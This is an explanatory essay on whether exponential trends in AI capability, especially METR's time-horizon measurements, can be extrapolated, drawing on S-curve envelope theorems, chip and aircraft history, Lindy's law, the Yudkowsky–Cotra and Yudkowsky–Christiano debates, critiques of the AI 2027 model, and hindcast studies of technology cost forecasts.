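Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a fixed stock of methods. They multiply k sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints:

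f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and the gap between midpoints, α, is at least 2. The proportional growth rate of a sigmoid is close to 1 long before its midpoint and close to 0 long after it. The proportional growth rate of the product of k sigmoids is therefore about k at first and falls by about 1 each time a method passes its midpoint.

Before the first midpoint, the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last, it follows roughly

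f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

which on a logarithmic plot is the left half of an upside-down parabola. After the last midpoint, the product is always at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings are left. Ge and colleagues describe the middle stretch as exponential growth with a shrinking base. In plainer terms, progress slows down the whole way.

The gradual slowdown depends on the theorem's simplifying assumption that every sigmoid grows at full speed from the start, even one whose midpoint is decades away. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model of METR's data, reasoning has no effect until developers start to use it, which is more realistic and changes the warning forecasters would get. The table compares the two versions for six equal methods that together start with a doubling time of four months.

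| Methods that have matured | All six rise from the start | Each starts when the last one matures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 4.8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 4 months |
| 6 | No growth | No growth |

In the last column, the trend is straight until the final method matures, then stops. A forecaster watching only the total would see no sign of this beforehand.

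The theorem applies only if the stock of methods is fixed. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's straight line as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep occurring. They accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee that this will continue.

### Transistors, clock speeds and aircraft

For three decades, chipmakers improved two things by the same means. When they made transistors smaller, more of them fitted on a chip, and each could switch faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why this didn't make chips overheat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

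P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length and the voltage by a factor s, then C and V both fall by s while f rises by s. Power per transistor falls by s², and so does the transistor's area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, because the transistors leaked too much current. With V fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in a fraction of the area. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors but almost stopped raising clock speeds. The table compares Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, with its Pentium 4 of 2004. It then compares the Pentium 4 with Nvidia's H100 of 2022 for density and with a 6.2-gigahertz Intel processor of 2024 for clock speed.

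| Measure | Doubling time, 1971 to 2004 | Doubling time after 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Highest clock speed | 2.7 years | 27 years |

The H100 is a graphics chip, which packs transistors more tightly than an ordinary processor, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth in density. Still, the two trends diverged after 33 years with nearly the same slope and the same cause. Anyone who extended the clock-speed line in 2004 would have expected more than 500 gigahertz by 2024.

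Chipmakers found a partial successor to rising clock speeds by putting several processors on each chip, and programmers split the work among them. But if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. The envelope kept rising for work that splits easily, including training AI models, but flattened for much of the rest.

Successors can also fail to appear because nobody wants to pay for them. Astral Codex Ten uses the airspeed record as its example of a series of technologies that ended. Jets replaced propellers, and the record reached about 3,500 km/h. The essay attributes the lack of further progress to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. Lockheed's SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at top speed, set that record in 1976, and the record still stands for crewed aircraft with air-breathing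 engines.

A jet had held the record in 1945 at 975 km/h, so the record speed doubled about every 16 or 17 years between then and 1976. Extending that line would put the record today at around 29,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Engineers still had ideas for faster aircraft after 1976. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound on a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. But spy satellites could do much of the SR-71's work, and airlines had given up supersonic passenger flights in 2003.

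### Technologies that improve in steps

The envelope argument assumes that each method follows an S-curve. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, rather than following the single S-curve that textbooks predict. A new technology was also expected to start below the old one and overtake it once, but some pairs crossed several times and others never did.

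If a technology improves in steps, someone who fits an S-curve during a long flat stretch will conclude that it has reached its limit, when it may be about to jump again.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues modeled the size of each step and the wait before the next for 25 technologies. Their model predicted better than exponentials and S-curves. More recent technologies improved faster than older ones, as Kurzweil would expect. Technologies that had already taken many steps then took smaller ones, with shorter waits. That pattern would keep g/A constant only if the waits shrink as fast as the steps.

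### Four methods of improving AI

AI developers have relied on at least four methods in recent years: pretraining, reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning, more computation at answer time, and training agents on long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

Pretraining seemed to have stopped producing gains in early 2025, but this may have been a temporary plateau. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, came out in February and did worse at mathematics than smaller models trained to reason. By April, OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw the model from its API. But in November, Google DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals gave better pretraining as one of two reasons for the improvement in Gemini 3 and said he saw no walls ahead, though he has an interest in saying so.

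The computing power used for reasoning training grew very quickly at first. OpenAI used about ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and still saw clear gains. In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing power as pretraining. This fits Ord's warning that there is little room left to scale up reinforcement learning easily.

The returns from computation at answer time were poor even at the start. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. On average, each doubling of computation raised the odds of success by less than 12%. A year later, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3's high-computation run at about 1/390 of the cost. Better models had largely replaced heavy computation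 at answer time on these puzzles.

Agent training is the newest of the four and the hardest to judge. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 Codex Max to compress what it has done so far when its working memory fills up, so that it can keep working on a task. METR measured its horizon as only 18% longer than GPT-5's. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon four times as long as GPT-5's, but Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to say how much of the increase came from agent training.

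A method can also level off on one measure and still lengthen the time horizon. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues on tasks made of many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing n steps when

p^n = 1/2

At 99% accuracy, n is 69. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Accuracy is near its limit of 100%, yet a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the task ten times longer. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula is too strict, but it shows why a plateau in accuracy per step needn't produce a plateau on METR's chart.

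### Hindsight, missing successors and late arrivals

A handful of S-curves will fit almost any rising series after the fact, because each curve adds three adjustable numbers. A defender of the straight line can also choose how to count methods so that their succession looks regular. For example, reasoning, answer-time computation and agent training could count as three methods or as one (reinforcement learning).

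The doubling time in Moore's law has also varied. Modis recounts that it was one year in Moore's original version of 1965, and that Moore changed it to two years in 1975. An Intel executive also put it at 18 months. Sood and colleagues calculate that over ten years, doubling annually multiplies performance by more than 1,000, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by 100. They quote Moore's remark that people apply his law to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on semi-log paper. The law can't be proved wrong unless someone states the doubling time in advance.

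Kurzweil deserves some credit because in 2001 he named his candidates for the next method. Memory chip makers now stack their circuits in layers, but nanotubes haven't replaced silicon. He predicted the general direction of computing more accurately than the methods engineers would use.

Another complaint is that Kurzweil chose technologies that had successors. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the charge that he cherry-picked his examples and the reply that this is of little use without specific counterexamples. Clock speed and airspeed are two such counterexamples.

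Suppose each change of method has an 80% chance of succeeding. Out of 30 technologies, about 12 will get through four changes. Someone who studies only those 12 will find that a successor always arrived, but each still has a 20% chance of failing at the next change. Even without this selection effect, four successes are a short record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of successes, gives 83% for a fifth success and only 50% for five more in a row.

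A successor technology may arrive late. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* discusses research by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor on why some new technologies replace old ones quickly while others take decades or never catch on. They studied both the technology itself and the other products and suppliers it depends on. In chipmaking, for example, the industry hoped to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but mass production began only around 2019. Transistors kept shrinking because engineers found ways to extend the old method for more than a decade. It lasted longer than expected, which partly offset the delay in its replacement.

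### Many small improvements

The best reply to these objections is that progress may come from many independent improvements rather than a few big methods. Kurzweil notes that a new type of circuit, a better way of wiring a chip and a better processor design each multiply a computer's power independently. If hundreds of people are making improvements like these, the timing of any one improvement hardly matters.

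Suppose improvements arrive at random and produce an average of six doublings every two years. If each one is worth six doublings, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in two years and growth stops for that time. If each one is worth only 0.06 doublings, a gain of about 4%, researchers need about 100 of them. The total will then nearly always be between 4.8 and 7.2 doublings, and growth would look very much like a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

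The calculation assumes that the improvements are independent, and in AI they often aren't. Many need the same chips for experiments, so a shortage would delay them all at once. Small improvements can also depend on a big one. Nobody could refine the training of reasoning models before there were reasoning models, and those refinements will run out unless somebody finds a new area to improve. Progress could then be smooth while each method is being refined and still stall before the next one is found.

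The speed-up around 2024 came when developers were adopting reasoning, which suggests that big methods matter in AI. But METR's November results showed no sign of the plateau that Ge and colleagues' two-part model predicted for mid-2026. Either reasoning had more gains left than they estimated, or other improvements, large or small, compensated as its gains slowed. Outsiders can't tell which, because AI companies publish too little about how they train their models.

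## Whether a trend needs a known cause to be trusted

If outsiders can't tell which methods keep METR's line straight, they can fairly ask why it should stay straight. But people have long relied on regularities they couldn't explain. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton worked out what causes the tides.

### Laws, trends and grue emeralds

Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law of nature holds everywhere and always, while a trend describes one place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. His example was population growth, which can continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Popper accepted that trends exist, but he criticized people who treat them as laws and so never ask what they depend on.

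A sailor can predict the tides without knowing what causes them because they depend on the Moon's orbit, which hardly changes in a thousand years. AI progress depends on chip factories, investors and a few thousand researchers, any of which could change within months. So a forecaster who extends an AI trend needs at least a rough idea of the conditions it depends on.

Nelson Goodman raised a stranger problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two different predictions about emeralds first examined later. Likewise, "time horizons double every four months" and "time horizons double every four months until the end of 2027 and then stop" fit today's data equally well.

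Goodman argued that people should project terms that have a history of successful use in predictions. That is a reason to prefer a plain exponential to one with an arbitrary stopping date. It gives little reason to prefer an exponential to an S-curve, which also has a long history of successful use.

The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that a statistical relation can change when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but governments could create jobs by accepting higher inflation only while workers and firms didn't expect it. Once they did, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

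AI trends have a similar weakness, because forecasts can influence the funding and policy that affect progress. Investors who expect the trend to continue will fund the chips that help sustain it, but a bad year could make them all cut back at once. A government that believed a forecast of automated AI research might restrict that research. Past data can't show how such changes would affect the trend if they haven't happened before.

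### Yudkowsky's case against surface trends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this kind of criticism to AI forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The essay is mostly imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain does about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive around the same time.

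Moravec's hardware forecast held up, but strong AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky dates machines capable of 10 trillion operations a second to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator had passed that speed in 2002.

According to Yudkowsky, the date when general AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec replies that even an error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by only ten years, since computers improve so fast. Yudkowsky answers that the brain's computing power is the wrong number to use. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect general AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

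This is an argument against using a trend to date an event, and it applies equally to someone who picks a time horizon and declares that research will be automated when the line reaches it. It is a weaker argument against the line itself, since Moravec's line was fine.

Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why Moore's law should stay on the same track for decades after computers match human intelligence. He reasoned that human researchers produce Moore's law, so the pace should change if AI researchers that think thousands of times faster take over. Kurzweil replied that faster research is what will keep the law on track. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as the cause and the research as the effect. He had a point, although if chips were also getting harder to improve, faster research could roughly offset the added difficulty. His objection implies that the line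 would bend upwards, which isn't what most critics of straight lines have in mind.

Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, then extended the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms until they reached that amount. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

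Both of them now look partly right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check by John Crox, who replaced the growth rates in an updated version of Cotra's model with measured ones. The model had assumed that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Using the measured rates moved the model's date for general AI to 2030.

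Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered that to about 1.3, but the measured rate for leading models was 3. Such a gap matters a great deal over many orders of magnitude. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

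Yudkowsky had also expected some new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, nothing so drastic had happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come early if existing methods succeeded quickly or researchers found better ones, and the first seems to be happening. So he was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but her trends were more useful than he thought.

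### Christiano's case for smooth progress

In late 2021, Yudkowsky argued in writing for weeks with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that the AI revolution would be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one possible.

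Christiano's "gradual" is quite fast by ordinary standards. In a 2018 essay he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles in a single year. AI then has large economic effects earlier, because the systems before the most powerful ones are already very useful.

Christiano expected smooth progress because valuable technologies attract competition. If a small improvement would make money, someone will usually make it before anyone makes a large one. Jumps are more likely where few people have been trying. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how big a jump DeepMind's AlphaGo was in 2016. Christiano could accept a jump in Go, though, because hardly anyone had spent much money on it before.

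Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to extrapolating smooth trends was human evolution. Brains grew gradually over millions of years, and then one species went to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting for the ability to build technology, which left plenty of room for a sudden gain once that ability appeared. AI companies, he argued, constantly select for useful abilities.

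Christiano had a partial explanation of why many trends are smooth, so he wasn't really defending trust in trends without known causes. His explanation also implies when to distrust a trend. A measure that companies have ignored could jump when they start to care about it, as could one controlled by a single company with no close rival.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their views implied similar things about the next few years. They eventually settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. Given those odds, the result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. It is also better evidence that the trend Christiano expected was too slow than that progress came in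 a leap.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Lindy's law, the rule that Astral Codex Ten proposes for trends whose causes are unknown, starts from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let u be the fraction of that life that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the trend is t years old, its whole life is t/u, which exceeds t + s years only if u is less than t/(t + s). Therefore

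chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s)

For a trend that is seven years old, the chance of ending within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Alexander illustrates the rule with two geysers. A sign says that one last erupted ten minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago. By the formula, the first has an 86% chance of erupting within the hour, and the second has a chance of about one in 900 million. (Alexander says that a trend will on average last as long again as it already has. That is true of the median. The mean under this rule is infinite.)

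The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, so he gave it a 75% chance of disappearing within 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

It is hard to decide how old an AI trend is. Alexander counts from 2019, but in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he identifies two kinks, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. The table applies the formula to each of these dates and to 2017, another start date he mentions.

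| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 76% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 64% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 29% |

The start date matters as much here as it did for METR's doubling times. Someone who thinks the 2024 break was real can't count the five years before it, because they belong to a trend that has ended. Someone who thinks 2019 and 2024 are equally likely start dates should put the chance that the trend ends within two years at 36%. Alexander could reply that he means the general improvement of AI, which did continue through 2024. But then the rule supports only the prediction that AI will probably keep improving, not any particular rate of improvement.

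The 22% also covers changes in either direction. A sharp speed-up in 2027 would count as the end of the current trend, so the 22% isn't the chance of a slowdown alone.

2026 may not be a random moment in the trend's life, because people start to pay attention to a trend once it has become impressive, which could be late.

The rule works better as a way of assigning the burden of proof, which is mostly how Alexander uses it. Someone who says AI will never reach a certain level should explain either what will stop it or why this trend should end sooner than the rule suggests. Alexander himself says that understanding the process is the best way to predict how long it will last.

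### A constant failure rate

Ord proposed a simple process that might lie behind time horizons. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length d is then

p = 2^(−d/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An AI that has an even chance of finishing a 12-hour task has one chance in four of finishing a 24-hour task.

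METR's usual curve is different. The table compares the two for a model with a 12-hour horizon, again taking β as 0.6.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 96 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Unlike a line through the 50% horizons, Ord's formula predicts the horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 98% horizon should be about 3% of it. A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 98% reliable only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes. All of these horizons should also grow at the same rate.

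METR's figures allow a rough test of the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 50 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure on the same task suite was 27, less than a third of the prediction.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours, but its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes instead of the 58 minutes that a single failure rate would give. GPT-5's results show a similar pattern. Among tasks of about two hours, it solved some every time and others never, whereas a single failure rate would have given it a similar chance on each.

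The test isn't conclusive because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. METR says it fits both horizons with one two-parameter curve, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. To measure a horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any errors in the tasks themselves.

Even if Ord's formula were exactly right, it wouldn't explain the straight line. The horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so saying that the horizon doubles every four months is the same as saying that the failure rate halves every four months, and something else has to explain why the failure rate falls.

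### Training data as the cause

One candidate is training data. On this account, a long task is a string of smaller subtasks drawn from a large pool, and the failure rate is the share of that pool that the AI hasn't yet learned to do. More examples of a kind of work, whether from the internet or from practice in simulated environments, reduce that share. If the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data D, then

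h = c · D^b

where c and b are constants. Exponential growth in data then produces exponential growth in the horizon, at a rate that depends on how fast the data grow.

Practice data for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, may be growing about tenfold a year. That can't last long, because generating the data takes compute. Growth might soon drop to fourfold a year, the rate at which compute is growing, and then to about 1.5-fold once companies have bought up most of the available chips. If horizons grow in proportion to data (b = 1), their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6 and then to more than 20, a slowdown that couldn't be predicted from the trend line alone.

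The account also predicts that abilities won't spread far beyond the work that models practise, so better coding shouldn't do much for medical discovery or for robots that handle objects. Horizons vary greatly between fields. METR puts the horizon of one 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. But METR also found similar growth rates in fields with very different horizons. That fits the account only if the data in those fields grew at similar rates, which nobody outside the companies has the information to check.

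Relevant data is also hard to define. If a model improves at a task without much apparent practice, a defender of the account can always say that something else in its training must have been similar. To make the account testable, researchers would have to measure similarity in advance.

### The singularity in AI 2027's model

The model published with the scenario *AI 2027* relied on a more ambitious mechanism. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, two of the forecasters behind the scenario, used the model to estimate when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder," an AI that could do the work of their best engineers much faster and more cheaply. They assigned a 40 to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

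A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this curve implies. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it, infinitely many doublings take

T0 + d·T0 + d²·T0 + … = T0/(1 − d)

With a T0 of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. This is another finite-time singularity. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would reach 15 minutes after 44 months and then cover every longer task in the remaining month.

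titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data that were almost impossible to tell apart over the existing points. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a few months. A further set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, spread the forecasts even more widely. The table shows when each reaches the two thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland had chosen for a superhuman coder.

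| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle upward bend | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves have clearly failed. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, far short of a month and a half. Its horizon was still four doublings above the 15 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a little over a year earlier, so the third curve has done better than METR's long-run line.

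titotal found plain mistakes as well. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The write-up also described a curve fitted to a research benchmark that the simulation never used.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. It attributes the backwards result to a bug and says that fixing it would delay the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together, the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

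They kept superexponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that growth must eventually become superexponential to reach it with finite compute. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned them for one-year tasks needs to learn little more for two-year tasks. titotal was sceptical because AI models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

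The argument about infinite horizons is good, but it doesn't establish when the trend starts to bend away from exponential growth. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which METR's tasks don't cover. The authors concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before horizons become infinite.

Their better answer to the nanosecond example was that if doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, an AI with a tiny horizon should start with a much longer doubling time. That avoids the absurd result, but forecasters still have to choose d. Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings without checking what his estimates would imply for the model. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7.

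The next table shows how much depends on this choice, using the simple formula and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| d | Three doublings | Ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 months | 45 months | Never |
| 0.98 | 13.2 months | 41 months | 19 years |
| 0.95 | 12.8 months | 36 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.92 | 12.4 months | 32 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.9 | 12.2 months | 29 months | 3.8 years |
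| 0.7 | 9.9 months | 15 months | 1.3 years |

Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.98 delays the singularity by 15 years, but it lengthens the first three doublings by only one month in total, which is too little for METR to detect.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model did, largely because the authors now expect less help from AI before that point. The new model still contains d, and according to METR, changing d can move the model's date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and offers an alternative with eight that doesn't use time horizons. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too vaguely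 defined to determine d precisely. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but it can also look more certain than it should.

The AI Futures Project defends modelling by arguing that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, as long as readers can see which numbers come from data. If a precise median depends on one person's feeling about how hard a four-month project is, it deserves no more trust than that feeling.

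### Knowing when to stop trusting the line

None of these mechanisms is good enough to predict a date. But a forecaster who knows one condition a trend depends on can watch that condition directly, without waiting for the trend line to bend.

Suppose the data account is roughly right, and growth in training data drops from tenfold to fourfold a year. The horizon's doubling time then rises from 3.6 to 6 months. If measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, the horizon will take nine months to fall to half its value on the old line. Someone who tracks the data can abandon the line nine months earlier than someone who tracks only the horizon.

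Other partial mechanisms give forecasters other things to watch. If the 80% horizon keeps falling further behind the 50% horizon, forecasters shouldn't use the 50% line to predict when companies will hand over work that has to be reliable. If AI is doing a growing share of AI research, a slope fitted to the years when people did nearly all of it may be too shallow. And if one company pulls far ahead, Christiano's reason for expecting small steps gets weaker.

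Knowing what drives a trend can also keep a forecaster from abandoning it too early. When GPT-4.5 disappointed people in early 2025, anyone who thought that AI progress came only from larger pretraining runs had good reason to expect a slowdown. But OpenAI had just increased the compute for reasoning training tenfold and was still seeing clear gains, so a forecaster who knew this had good reason to keep extrapolating the trend for a while longer.

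## How trend extrapolation has performed in other technologies

METR's series covers only seven years, too short a period to show how often such trends continue. Many older technologies have decades of cost records, so researchers can pick a past date, extend a straight line from the data before it, and compare that forecast with what happened. Forecasters call this a hindcast.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

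In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. At each point in a record, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data only, forecast costs in later years, and compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

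One of the formulas was a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which they call Moore's law even when the product is beer:

cost = B · e^(−mt)

Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It relates cost to x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four formulas used annual production, a one-year lag or a combination of variables.

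Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the straight line did almost as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecast's accuracy depends more on the technology than on which of these formulas is used.

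The two formulas nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) becomes e^(−wgt), and Wright's law becomes a straight line on a logarithmic plot against time, with m = w · g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports further hindcasts in which Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two formulas usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

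### How far off a straight line should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and modelled each as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a forecast starts from the latest value instead of from the fitted line. Forecasts made this way were more accurate than those from the usual regression, especially over short periods.

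For AI, that suggests starting a forecast from the latest model even when it is far above the trend line, as Claude Opus 4.6 was. But METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, and a forecast that starts from a mismeasured point carries the whole error forward.

If a forecaster estimates the slope from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The second comes from the error in the slope, whose effect grows the further the line extends. A longer record reduces only the second term. The table gives the square root of the formula, in multiples of K.

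| Years ahead | 2-year record | 7-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast one year ahead. But when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, error in the estimated slope contributes as much to the squared error as all the future shocks combined.

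Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast error on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast progress tended to follow one another. Adding one parameter for this persistence brought the model into line with the data. For a five-year forecast based on a seven-year record, the change raises the expected error from 2.9 to about 3.8 times the typical yearly deviation from the trend.

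Applying this to time horizons requires a value for K. Horizons grew by about 3.8 doublings in the year to February 2026, twice the long-run average. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from the average by one doubling. The typical forecast error is then about one doubling after one year, 1.9 after two and 3.8 after five. The five-year error is a factor of 14, but on METR's long-run trend it shifts the date at which horizons reach a given length by only about two years. Roughly one five-year forecast in three would miss by more than this.

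The true errors could well be larger, because among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Applying Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship to METR's long-run trend would give a K of about 1.4 doublings.

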